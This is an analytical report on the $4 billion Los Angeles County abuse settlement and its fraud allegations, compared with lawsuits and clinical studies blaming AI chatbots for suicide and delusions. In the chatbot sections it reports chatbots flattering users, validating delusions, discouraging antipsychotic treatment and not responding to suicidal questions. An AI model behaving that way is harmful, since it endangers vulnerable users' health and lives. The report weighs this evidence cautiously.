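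The county wanted to avoid a jury. In 2023 a jury had awarded $135 million against a school district for the abuse of two students, and 30 verdicts of that size would total more than $4 billion. In April 2025 the county announced it would pay $4 billion to settle about 6,800 claims, the largest sexual abuse settlement in American history. Its lawyers had taken no depositions and did not know the names of thousands of the plaintiffs. Andy Baum, the county's outside lawyer, called it an "inventory settlement" and told the judge that the county lacked "the most fundamental information" about the cases.

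The total then passed 11,000. Thousands of people filed after the settlement was announced, according to *District Attorney Hochman Announces Criminal Investigation Into Potentially Fraudulent Sex Abuse Claims* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2025). Sharman instead says the number rose as the county finished verifying claims, which is hard to reconcile with what Baum told the judge. Because the county had agreed to a fixed sum, each new claimant reduced the others' shares, and the average fell from about $590,000 a claim to about $360,000, before legal fees. Late filing is weak evidence of lying, though, because news of a settlement also reaches survivors who had thought they could not sue.

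Lawyers had a strong financial incentive to add plaintiffs. Under the first payment plan, a plaintiff could skip the review and take $150,000, while those who went through it would get at least $100,000 unless the reviewer suspected fraud. If the reviewer did suspect fraud, the county could still pay the plaintiff $50,000 to end the matter. Downtown LA Law Group, a firm best known for car accident cases, represented more than 2,700 of the plaintiffs and charged 45 percent, or $67,500 for a client who skipped the review.

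California also requires plaintiffs over 40 to file a therapist's certificate that their claim has a reasonable basis. Downtown LA Law Group filed many of its older clients' suits without one, and the county's lawyers did not object because they wanted those cases in the settlement. The firm later said it had supplied nearly all the certificates.

### Cash outside the benefits office

In October 2025, the Los Angeles Times' *In the biggest sex abuse settlement in U.S. history* provided the first evidence that plaintiffs were being paid to sue. Reporters spent two weeks outside a county benefits office in South Los Angeles, where vendors offer poor people free phones and small payments for medical tests. Seven people there said recruiters had paid them to sue the county, and those who named a sum said they had received between about $20 and $200. Downtown LA Law Group had filed suits for all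 seven.

Two of them said that recruiters had told them to invent the abuse. Carlshawn Stovall, who said he had never been in juvenile hall, described getting about $20 and a postcard-sized script with the facility, dates and abuse he was to claim. The recruiter assured him that the county no longer had records to check. Stovall lost the script before the law firm called, so he made up a story about probation officers watching him in the shower. The firm filed suit for him after a call that he said lasted less than ten minutes.

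Juan Fajardo, who sold phones beside the recruiters, gave them a relative's name and a false birth date. He described staff filming boys in the showers and touching them during searches because, he said, "that's what everyone was saying." He also said he saw a recruiter take the law firm's call on a customer's new phone, tell a story of abuse in the customer's name, and keep the $50.

The firm denied the allegations, saying that it does not pay clients to sue, that nobody had authority to make payments on its behalf, and that it would cut ties with anyone who did. One plaintiff said that the firm's receptionist had handed him a $100 check. The newspaper could not reach the recruiters, so its reporting does not establish who was paying them. California forbids nonlawyers from recruiting clients for a law firm in this way, whether or not the claims are true.

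By June 2026, the Los Angeles Times (2026) had found nine people who said they were paid, four of whom said they had made up their claims. Reporters had looked where the recruiters worked, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate the rate of made-up claims among the firm's 2,700 clients, let alone among all 11,000 plaintiffs. Payment also does not show that a claim is false. Most of the original seven said that staff had abused them and that they had not planned to sue until a stranger offered them cash.

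Most of the suits contained only a pseudonym, an unnamed abuser and a sentence or two about the abuse, so a reader would struggle to tell genuine claims from false ones. In the silica litigation, a doctor was caught because he repeated the same misspelled sentence in 237 reports. Repetition is much weaker evidence of fabrication in the abuse suits, because children in one institution may have suffered the same abuse from the same staff.

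Andrew Morrow, the lawyer who led the firm's abuse cases, said the firm caught false claims by sending clients to therapy. Four of the clients the newspaper interviewed said they never heard from the firm after the day they signed. A therapist might recognize real distress in the others, but distress alone would not show whether a man had been in a particular juvenile hall thirty years earlier. The firm also said it had accepted only 2,700 of the more than 13,000 people who approached it. That high rejection rate does not show whether the firm could detect a rehearsed lie.

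Becker Law Group told the court that four of its clients had admitted they were not abused. Slater Slater Schulman, which had about 3,700 clients, said that one man "should not have been included," although it had earlier said when and where staff assaulted him.

### The district attorney's 81 percent

Nathan Hochman, Los Angeles County's district attorney, opened a criminal investigation in November 2025. He promised claimants who admitted to filing false claims that he would not use their statements against them, but made no such offer to lawyers, doctors or recruiters. In January he asked the county to wait six months before paying. The county put about $396.4 million into a trust and held it there, according to Insurance Journal's *LA County Told to Pause $4B in Abuse Payouts* (2026).

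In June 2026, District Attorney Hochman asked the court to stop payments until December 31 in the juvenile hall and camp cases, which made up most of the lawsuits, but not in the cases from foster homes or the MacLaren shelter. In *District Attorney Hochman Files Application to Intervene* (Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, 2026), he said fraud might account for "as much as 81 percent" of the claimants. At the hearing, he told Judge Lawrence Riff that databases suggested most plaintiffs had never been in the facilities where they said staff abused them. He would not name the databases in public but offered to give the judge the details in private.

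This method can miss people who were in custody because California law requires counties to destroy many juvenile records. Suppose, with invented figures, that 9,000 of 10,000 claimants really were in custody and that records survive for one in five of them. A search would fail to find 7,200 of the real detainees and all 1,000 of the others. It would flag 82 percent of the claimants as suspicious when only 10 percent had made false claims. Hochman's databases may be far more complete, but nobody can convert his 81 percent into a rate of fraud without knowing how often they miss someone who was in custody.

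Plaintiffs and their lawyers say the records missed people. The news report *$4 billion sex abuse case in limbo* (2026) describes a client of the lawyer Raymond Boucher who was on the district attorney's list, although school transcripts placed the client at the shelter. Steven Krueger, 63, said prosecutors had flagged him because they found no record of him. "I ain't no fraudster," he said. Karlina Howard, who sued over abuse at MacLaren, said the county's lawyers had pressed survivors for more proof of things they had been too frightened to tell anyone as children.

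Delay also cost the claimants money, because many had borrowed against their expected payments at high interest. Boucher estimated that six more months of delay could cost them up to $30 million. One man expected his loans of about $10,000 to grow to about $25,000.

On June 25, Riff refused to let Hochman intervene. Sharman reports that the judge found Hochman had no standing to challenge an agreement between the county and the plaintiffs. The ruling therefore did not determine how many claims were false. It allowed the county to proceed with the first $600 million in payments, which were due to start in early July.

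By then the county had tightened its own checks. Every plaintiff must now describe the abuse in writing under penalty of perjury, retired judges review the claims, and anyone they find to have lied gets nothing. Claims from Downtown LA Law Group go through an extra review. The oath makes lying riskier for someone using a script, but it doesn't give reviewers any new facts to check.

As of December 2026, the 81 percent figure is still an allegation. Between mid-October and mid-November, the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced no charges over the abuse claims, according to its *News Releases & Advisories* (2026). The State Bar did bring disciplinary charges against the founders of Downtown LA Law Group in June, but those were for practicing law in states where they had no license, according to Bloomberg Law's *Three Attorneys at Los Angeles Law Firm Face Discipline Charges*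 (2026). Los Angeles County's *LA County Counsel Continues AB 218 Anti-Fraud Efforts* reports that the county has received about 5,000 more cases.

### The other 414 claims

Some plaintiffs had refused to join the $4 billion deal. In October 2025 the county agreed to pay $828 million to settle 414 separate claims. The average was $2 million per claim, more than five times the average in the first deal. Manly, Stewart & Finaldi, one of the firms that negotiated the second settlement, says it worked with two others. Sharman includes Downtown LA Law Group among the firms involved, but the Los Angeles Times had described Manly's firm as one of three that stayed out of the first deal.

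The lead case in the $828 million settlement was set for trial before the end of 2025, according to Daily Journal's *LA County reaches $828M abuse settlement for juveniles*. A lawyer who expects a trial has to find out where the client was, who the abuser was and who else might remember, because the defense will ask. Daily Journal's *$828M LA County sex abuse case pays out as $4B deal falters* (2026) called the $828 million settlement "well-prepared," and by March it was paying plaintiffs while the $4 billion settlement was stalled.

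The higher average does not prove that the 414 claims were more often true. Firms that expect a trial may choose clients with the worst injuries, or whose abusers had already been named by others, and turn away survivors whose claims are just as honest but harder to prove. John Manly, who guessed that a third of the claims in the larger settlement were bogus, also had an interest in the contrast and gave no count to support his figure. Preparing 11,000 claims as thoroughly would take years, and Boucher told the judge that even a six-month delay would mean some of his clients died before they were paid.

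## Complaints against chatbot companies and how plaintiffs reached court

Unlike the Los Angeles abuse claims, lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicide, delusions and other harm still number in the dozens, few enough for a court to examine each one. So far the public knows them mainly from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. In a complaint, the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they hope to prove, and none of it is evidence.

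### From one family to 33 coordinated suits

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide. He believed he was in love with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities, and had confided suicidal thoughts to it. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), his mother, Megan Garcia, contacted the lawyer Meetali Jain in May 2024. That October, Garcia brought the first US wrongful-death suit against a generative AI company. She sued Character Technologies (which runs the app), its two founders and Google. By her account, as reported by the law firm Winston & Strawn, her son died less than a year after he began using the app.

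Character Technologies asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that users had a First Amendment right to receive what it generated. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the product claims go forward in a narrow ruling. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her ruling that the app is a product where the claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

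Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' free speech rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) overstates her decision by reporting that she ruled the output was not speech at all. She also did not decide what caused the boy's death, because a judge hearing a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

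In July 2026 Character.AI told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had settled all the claims in the families' suits over injuries to minors, so no jury will decide them. Its statement didn't include the amount. The settlement doesn't show that the claims were true, since companies also pay to avoid a trial.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Jain's organization, Tech Justice Law, filed seven more suits. Eight days later, they asked California's courts to put all eight cases before one judge. In their petition, they called the cases a "newly emerging mass tort" and relied on a 1992 ruling in favor of coordinating some 600 breast-implant suits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on February 3. By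 then, four more cases had joined. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and a bank acting for another victim's estate, both clients of the law firm Edelson PC, opposed it.

The litigation has grown more slowly than the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted. In July, they told the judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. On December 1, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33. The number rose from 12 to 33 in ten months, or by about two a month.

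In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) recorded thirteen complaints filed against OpenAI on October 13 and 14. Eight came from state attorneys general, four from individuals or families who alleged injuries, and one from a mother who objected to the collection of children's data. Tech Justice Law expected its new injury cases to join the San Francisco proceeding.

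Other suits are outside the San Francisco proceeding. In April 2026, Edelson PC filed seven in federal court for victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Another 30 followed in September, according to a Guardian item that Edelson PC (2026) posted on its website. If none of these replaced an earlier suit, the shooting has led to 37 cases, more than that proceeding includes. Google faces separate suits over its chatbot, Gemini.

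States have also sued. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October. These eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that California joined them in November. These states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety. They don't need to recruit injured clients, so their suits do not belong in a count of injury claims.

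### The harms alleged

Suicide is the most common allegation in the early ChatGPT cases. Five of the eight people in the November 2025 petition had died, at ages ranging from 16 to 48. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, Charbel, alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias into dark philosophy, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Charbel said the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This suggests that the theme persisted, but it doesn't show whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to it.

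Other plaintiffs allege AI-associated delusions, meaning false fixed beliefs that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin, came to believe he had discovered how to bend space and time. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* states that he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025 and lost his home. Fortune (2025) noted that the November suits alleged harm even to people with no earlier mental illness. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a later plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions. He has to prove that ChatGPT worsened an existing illness rather than caused one.

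Plaintiffs in these suits usually describe dependence as a step toward some other injury. People who contacted Jain described losing sleep and withdrawing from friends and family, and she said some used a chatbot for 10 to 16 hours a day at their worst.

Suits over medical advice are different because the plaintiffs complain of wrong information. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* concerns a woman whose parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* concerns a man who says he delayed treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In such cases, ordinary medical tests can often establish what happened in the body, but the plaintiff must still prove that the patient relied on the advice.

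Finally, some plaintiffs were hurt by a person who had used a chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was a threat. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the victims rely more on what OpenAI knew than on what ChatGPT wrote. Edelson PC (2026) says the company's safety staff reviewed the shooter's account eight months before the attack and urged managers to tell the police. The managers allegedly refused. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized.

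Joel Gavalas says that Gemini drew his son Jonathan, 36, into a delusional world, and that Jonathan then attempted a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport and later died by suicide. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes another Gemini case, in which a North Carolina couple say that their 13-year-old daughter became obsessed with the chatbot on a school laptop.

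### What the plaintiffs call a defect

The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases blame a combination of features: the chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users, known as sycophancy, its memory for personal details, its humanlike manner, its constant availability, its invitations to keep talking and its weak response to signs of crisis.

Their theory is that these features reinforce one another. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he may have found a new law of physics, and it praises the idea. The memory feature carries the idea into the next day's conversation, so he does not start over with a neutral assistant. Because the chatbot writes like a warm friend, he trusts it and spends less time with people who might disagree. When he mentions that he has stopped sleeping, it continues as before. He could become seriously ill over several weeks even if no single reply looked outrageous by itself.

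Some of these features are easier to call product defects than others. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) states that OpenAI added memory in 2024 and turned it on by default. A default setting is clearly a design choice. Flattery is harder to classify under Conway's distinction, because users encounter it only in the chatbot's words. The Habib family's objection to dark philosophy is even closer to an objection to ideas. Plaintiffs can reply that they are challenging how OpenAI trained the model to respond, not any one opinion it expressed.

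A design claim also raises the question of what a safer product would look like. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words. That makes it difficult to identify the faulty part. But an engineer can turn memory off by default, or make the chatbot end a conversation after a user talks about suicide, without understanding each word choice.

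The plaintiffs told the court that their eight original cases all involved GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and harm in or after April 2025. This was a strong argument for handling the cases together, but it will weaken as newer cases arrive. Habib died a year later, and Florida's lawyers list several newer models OpenAI had released by then. Evidence about GPT-4o's flattery might not apply to the version he used.

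### The companies' answers

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. If the judge agrees, the plaintiffs could lose their strict-liability claims, which do not require proof that the company was careless. They would still have their negligence claims. Courts have disagreed on the same question about social media. In 2023, one California judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the state examined the platforms feature by feature. In May 2026, Google responded to a father's suit by arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable subject for product claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

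The companies can also invoke free speech, as Character Technologies did, or Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many suits over what other people post. Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by focusing their claims on product design. That approach worked against social media companies in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the design of Instagram and YouTube and awarded $6 million.

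Other defenses concern the individual plaintiff. Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that excessive chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that had already begun. This objection is serious because a person who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and write for hours to anyone who will answer. Companies may also argue that a user deliberately got around the safeguards, or that suicide was the person's own act.

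OpenAI has not said publicly that ChatGPT caused these injuries. Its spokesperson called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had worked with clinicians to improve how ChatGPT recognizes distress. Plaintiffs may cite these changes as proof that a safer design was possible all along, but a later improvement does not prove that the old version harmed a particular user.

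### How plaintiffs reached their lawyers

Many of the known plaintiffs seem to have sought help after a crisis. Garcia contacted Jain herself. Charbel Habib suspected something was wrong after watching his son's final video. Lebanese police examined the boy's devices, and the family waited three months for information before finding American lawyers. By these accounts, which come from the plaintiffs and their lawyers, the chatbot plaintiffs reached court very differently from the silica plaintiffs, who often learned of their illness from the lawyers who wanted to represent them.

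By July 2026 about 250 people, roughly 80 percent of them men, had contacted Jain's organization about harm they attributed to chatbots. Bernard and Hendrix count 16 suits by the group against OpenAI in California, including the October cases. Even counting the six Character.AI cases that the group and the Social Media Victims Law Center had pending in late 2025, fewer than one in ten contacts had led to a suit. Some of the remaining complaints may still be under investigation or may have gone to other lawyers. As in the Los Angeles abuse cases, a low acceptance rate does not show how well the lawyers check claimants' stories.

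Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center also campaign for changes in how companies design technology, so they have reason to choose cases that will persuade the public. Tech Justice Law (2026) described Habib as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, which may be entirely accurate. But if lawyers prefer plaintiffs with no earlier illness, this selection bias will make chatbots look more dangerous to healthy people than they are, even if every plaintiff is honest.

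Press coverage also brings claimants to lawyers, and support groups such as the Human Line Project may do the same. Edelson PC says it filed most of its leading cases before the harm was widely reported. If so, those plaintiffs had little chance to copy a familiar story. Later plaintiffs will have read about earlier ones, which may help them recognize a real injury but also influence how they describe it.

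Advertising for claimants had begun by February 2026, when the website Top Class Actions ran a paid advertisement for two law firms (Waite, 2026). It invited anyone who had relied on an AI platform and suffered "physical or emotional harm" within 60 days to fill out a form. The form goes to lawyers, their agents or a claims-processing firm. The 60-day limit does little to test causation, because anyone who uses a chatbot every day will have used one shortly before any injury. More usefully, the advertisement mentions chat logs and medical records as supporting documents.

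Wisner Baum's advertising lists emotional manipulation and dependency as harms alongside suicide and psychosis. Rafferty Domnick Cunningham & Yaffa's *AI Chatbot Injury and Wrongful Death Lawyers* warns families not to assume that a tragedy makes an AI company legally responsible. Broad criteria will attract more people with mild or doubtful injuries, but these people have only answered an advertisement, and a careful firm can still turn them away.

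### Five comparisons with silica

| Marker | Silica | Chatbot injury suits, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | More than 10,000 in one federal proceeding | 33 in the San Francisco proceeding, plus dozens elsewhere |
| Who diagnosed | 12 doctors, almost none of whom had treated the plaintiffs | Not public for most plaintiffs; Irwin had long hospital stays before he sued |
| Who took the history | Receptionists and law firms' staff | Lawyers and, for Habib, police; web forms for people who answer advertisements |
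| How recruiters earned money | Up to $750 for each person diagnosed and signed up | Advertising fees; no known payment per diagnosis |
| Overlap with earlier claims | At least 6,000 plaintiffs had also claimed for asbestosis | None known |

The difference in numbers matters most, because lawyers have less reason to check each claim when they expect a group settlement. In the discussion with Frances, psychiatrist Joe Pierre refers to thousands of suits over chatbots, but he had just described verdicts against Meta and Google over social media and probably confused the two. Edelson PC says it represents dozens of families, that its cases are not "cookie-cutter," and that its own technologists investigate them. This is the firm's own account, but investigating each case is at least feasible with dozens of clients.

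Diagnosis is the weakest point in the chatbot suits. The petition to the Superior Court of California attributed "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people but named no doctor who had made the diagnosis. It used the label even for Adam Raine, although Edelson PC's summary of his parents' suit describes dependence and suicidal thoughts, not delusions. Irwin's hospital records from before the lawsuit should show what doctors observed. Experts hired for the case will have to infer a diagnosis from messages and relatives' memories if the person died without seeing a psychiatrist.

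The documents also show signs of copying. The Star's *'Artificial evil'* (2025) found that the first paragraphs of all seven November complaints ended with the same sentence, which called the tragedy "the predictable result of Defendants' deliberate design choices." The petition lists wrongful-death claims for two living plaintiffs, Irwin and Hannah Madden, and gives two different ages for a man who died. These mistakes suggest that lawyers reused text in a hurry. They are much less troubling than the copied sentences in the silica reports, which a doctor presented as his own findings about each patient.

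The two law firms that sued over the Soelberg killings have different clients. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that one represents his estate and the other his mother's. Overlap is more likely between chatbot suits and social media suits, because the Social Media Victims Law Center works on both and the alleged injuries are similar. A teenager could blame Instagram for depression in one case and ChatGPT in another. Both claims could be true, unlike most of the paired asbestos and silica diagnoses, but a court would need to see both before deciding how much harm each product had done.

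None of the court papers, news reports and law-firm pages cited here describes a fabricated chatbot claim or a plaintiff paid to sue, and none mentions litigation lenders. This is only modest reassurance, because discovery exposed the silica diagnoses, and the chatbot plaintiffs' lawyers said in November 2025 that discovery in their cases had not begun. Mass-produced chatbot claims are therefore a possible future problem, and the risk depends on how many more people sue and how lawyers find them. Mississippi's silicosis filings grew more than a hundredfold in a single year, so the small number of chatbot claims could also rise quickly if companies begin paying for unchecked ones.

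## Self-reports and clinical cases of chatbot-linked illness

Only a few dozen people have sued over chatbots, but many more say that one harmed them or a relative. In August 2025 the Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal, began collecting their accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analyzed the 185 usable accounts received by early February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and other people, mostly close relatives and partners, wrote the remaining 90.

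Clinicians working in pairs read all 185 accounts and judged that 102, or 55 percent, clearly described delusions. The beliefs were grandiose in 58 of the 102, and in 47 the person thought the AI was conscious. Fifty described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The full set of 185 accounts included 39 hospital admissions, 31 lost jobs and four deaths by suicide.

Everyone in the sample had sought a place to report harm. People who used chatbots heavily without trouble had no reason to fill in the form, so the 55 percent figure doesn't measure how often chatbot users become deluded. The researchers worked from unverified written answers, and "validation" means only that a respondent described it. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection," similar to doctors' early reports of problems with a new drug, and say they are not evidence of cause. The head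 of the Human Line Project co-wrote the paper, but researchers at King's College London did the coding independently, and nobody's pay depended on the results, whereas the silica screeners' fees did.

### What users and relatives reported

| Recorded as present | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
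| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The overall figure for earlier mental illness, 32.4 percent, combines reports from users with reports from relatives and friends, whose form had no question about earlier diagnoses. The 8.9 percent from relatives and friends therefore counts only those who happened to mention one. The users' own reports give a better figure, with more than half reporting an earlier diagnosis. Only 8 of the 95 users reported an earlier psychotic disorder, which involves a loss of contact with reality, including delusions and hallucinations.

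The form for relatives and friends also named many harms in advance. It had direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from others and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive. Another question listed 13 harms to tick, including psychosis, delusions, addictions and divorce. A mother who would have written only that her son talked about nothing but ChatGPT could tick "Delusions" instead. A list can also remind people of real events, and few parents would tick "Arrest" just because it was listed. But a tick beside "Psychosis" is not a doctor's diagnosis. The direct questions probably also partly explain why the figures for isolation and belief in a conscious AI are high.

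Morrin and colleagues suggest that the gaps may also arise because people in the middle of a delusion don't recognize it and because relatives write in mainly about the most severe cases. The gaps are reversed in the last two rows of the table, probably because relatives could see someone withdraw but seldom saw what the chatbot had written.

### How far the raters agreed

Before a third rater settled their differences, the two raters gave the same answer about delusions on 70.8 percent of the accounts. They would have agreed on some of those by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this: 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. It is calculated as

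kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

For delusions, kappa was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39 percent of accounts. The raters agreed on about 71 percent, which is just over half of the possible improvement on chance. They disagreed on about 54 of the 185 accounts, though some of these disagreements may have been small, because the raters could also choose "possibly mentioned."

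The raters agreed better on most concrete events. Kappa was 1.00 for deaths by suicide and 0.74 for hospital admission, but only 0.35 for whether this was the person's first mental illness, a question that often decides a lawsuit. Certified X-ray readers also disagreed, but they could examine the film itself. Even perfect agreement would not make an account true, since two raters can read a mistaken account the same way.

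In the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' theory. The timing may also reflect how the accounts were collected, since the form opened in August 2025 and could have drawn people whose troubles were recent. Morrin and colleagues add that more people were using chatbots by then.

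Other studies of self-selected participants describe similar experiences. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or grand theories. Such studies may not be independent of one another. Futurism reported that the Human Line Project also supplied many of the chat logs for a Stanford study of full conversations, so some of the same people may appear in both that study and the 185 accounts.

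### Cases that doctors published

A doctor treating a patient can check much that can't be checked through a web form. In *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues describe Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. After 36 hours without sleep, she asked ChatGPT to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned that it could not replace him, but it also wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

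Her psychiatrists read the chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped her delusions form. She also had a history of depression and took a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder. Three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and slept badly again, the delusions returned, largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The second episode suggests that she could become ill without the chatbot's encouragement, but it does not rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first, which may have left her more vulnerable.

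In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken hallucinogenic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He gave the doctors a transcript in which ChatGPT praised his spiritual awakening and played down the possibility of mania. They still thought the drugs were the more likely cause and called any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

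The transcript was better evidence that ChatGPT had affected the patient's treatment than that it had caused his illness. ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. He accepted it once he was on the ward, so the delay was short. In a worse case, a plaintiff might be able to prove that a chatbot delayed treatment even if nobody could prove that it caused the illness.

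The order of events can also count against a chatbot as the cause. The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) already had a psychosis diagnosis and a prescription before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she arrived at the hospital with a fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, and doctors ordered extensive physical tests. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports another case of psychosis that occurred alongside drug use.

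Each of these five patients had an earlier illness or another possible cause, but that is not true of every known case. Danish psychiatrists treated a man with no earlier illness, family history or drug use who became manic during weeks of heavy ChatGPT use, though he was under severe stress at the time. Doctors choose which patients to write about, so case reports can't show how common either kind of case is.

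### Searches of hospital records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched their records after noticing more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes the search, which covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the notes for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which left 73. Raters judged that using a chatbot had worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

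The raters thought a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three of the 28 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. These ratings support claims that a chatbot worsened an illness more than claims that it created one.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but doctors may also take a fuller history from new patients and so record chatbot use more often. Twenty-four of the 28 had received outpatient treatment before, so a first psychotic episode need not be a first mental illness.

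A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT." Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, mostly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, called this "the tip of the iceberg" because the team could find only what staff had written down. He also thought that part of the increase in recorded cases over time came from growing awareness among staff.

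Both teams judged from clinical notes rather than the conversations, so their counts, 28 and 38, are poor estimates of how often chatbots harm patients. The counts could be far too low if staff seldom asked about chatbots, but they may also include patients who would have deteriorated anyway.

### Is "AI psychosis" a diagnosis?

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognized diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments over whether it should become one. Recognition would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers a common definition and help regulators count cases. Although people have long had delusions about technology, the illness may also be new in one respect, because a chatbot can help build the delusion reply by reply.

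On the other side, doctors can already diagnose a brief psychosis or a manic episode and record chatbot use as a possible trigger. The name also implies a cause that nobody has established. Au Yeung and colleagues also warn of a looping effect, in which people start to understand their experiences through a label they have read about, perhaps even one they learned from a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, describes patients who arrive saying ChatGPT told them they have bipolar disorder.

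Some of the disagreement is only about the term "AI psychosis". *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats the condition as a modern form of a familiar illness but accepts that chatbots make it easier to collude with a delusion. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use the term only as a description. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, 58 of the 94 members who answered called it misleading but concerning, and eight called it overblown. JMIR Publications reports that most members reject it as a diagnosis, although the multiple-choice question did not cover that.

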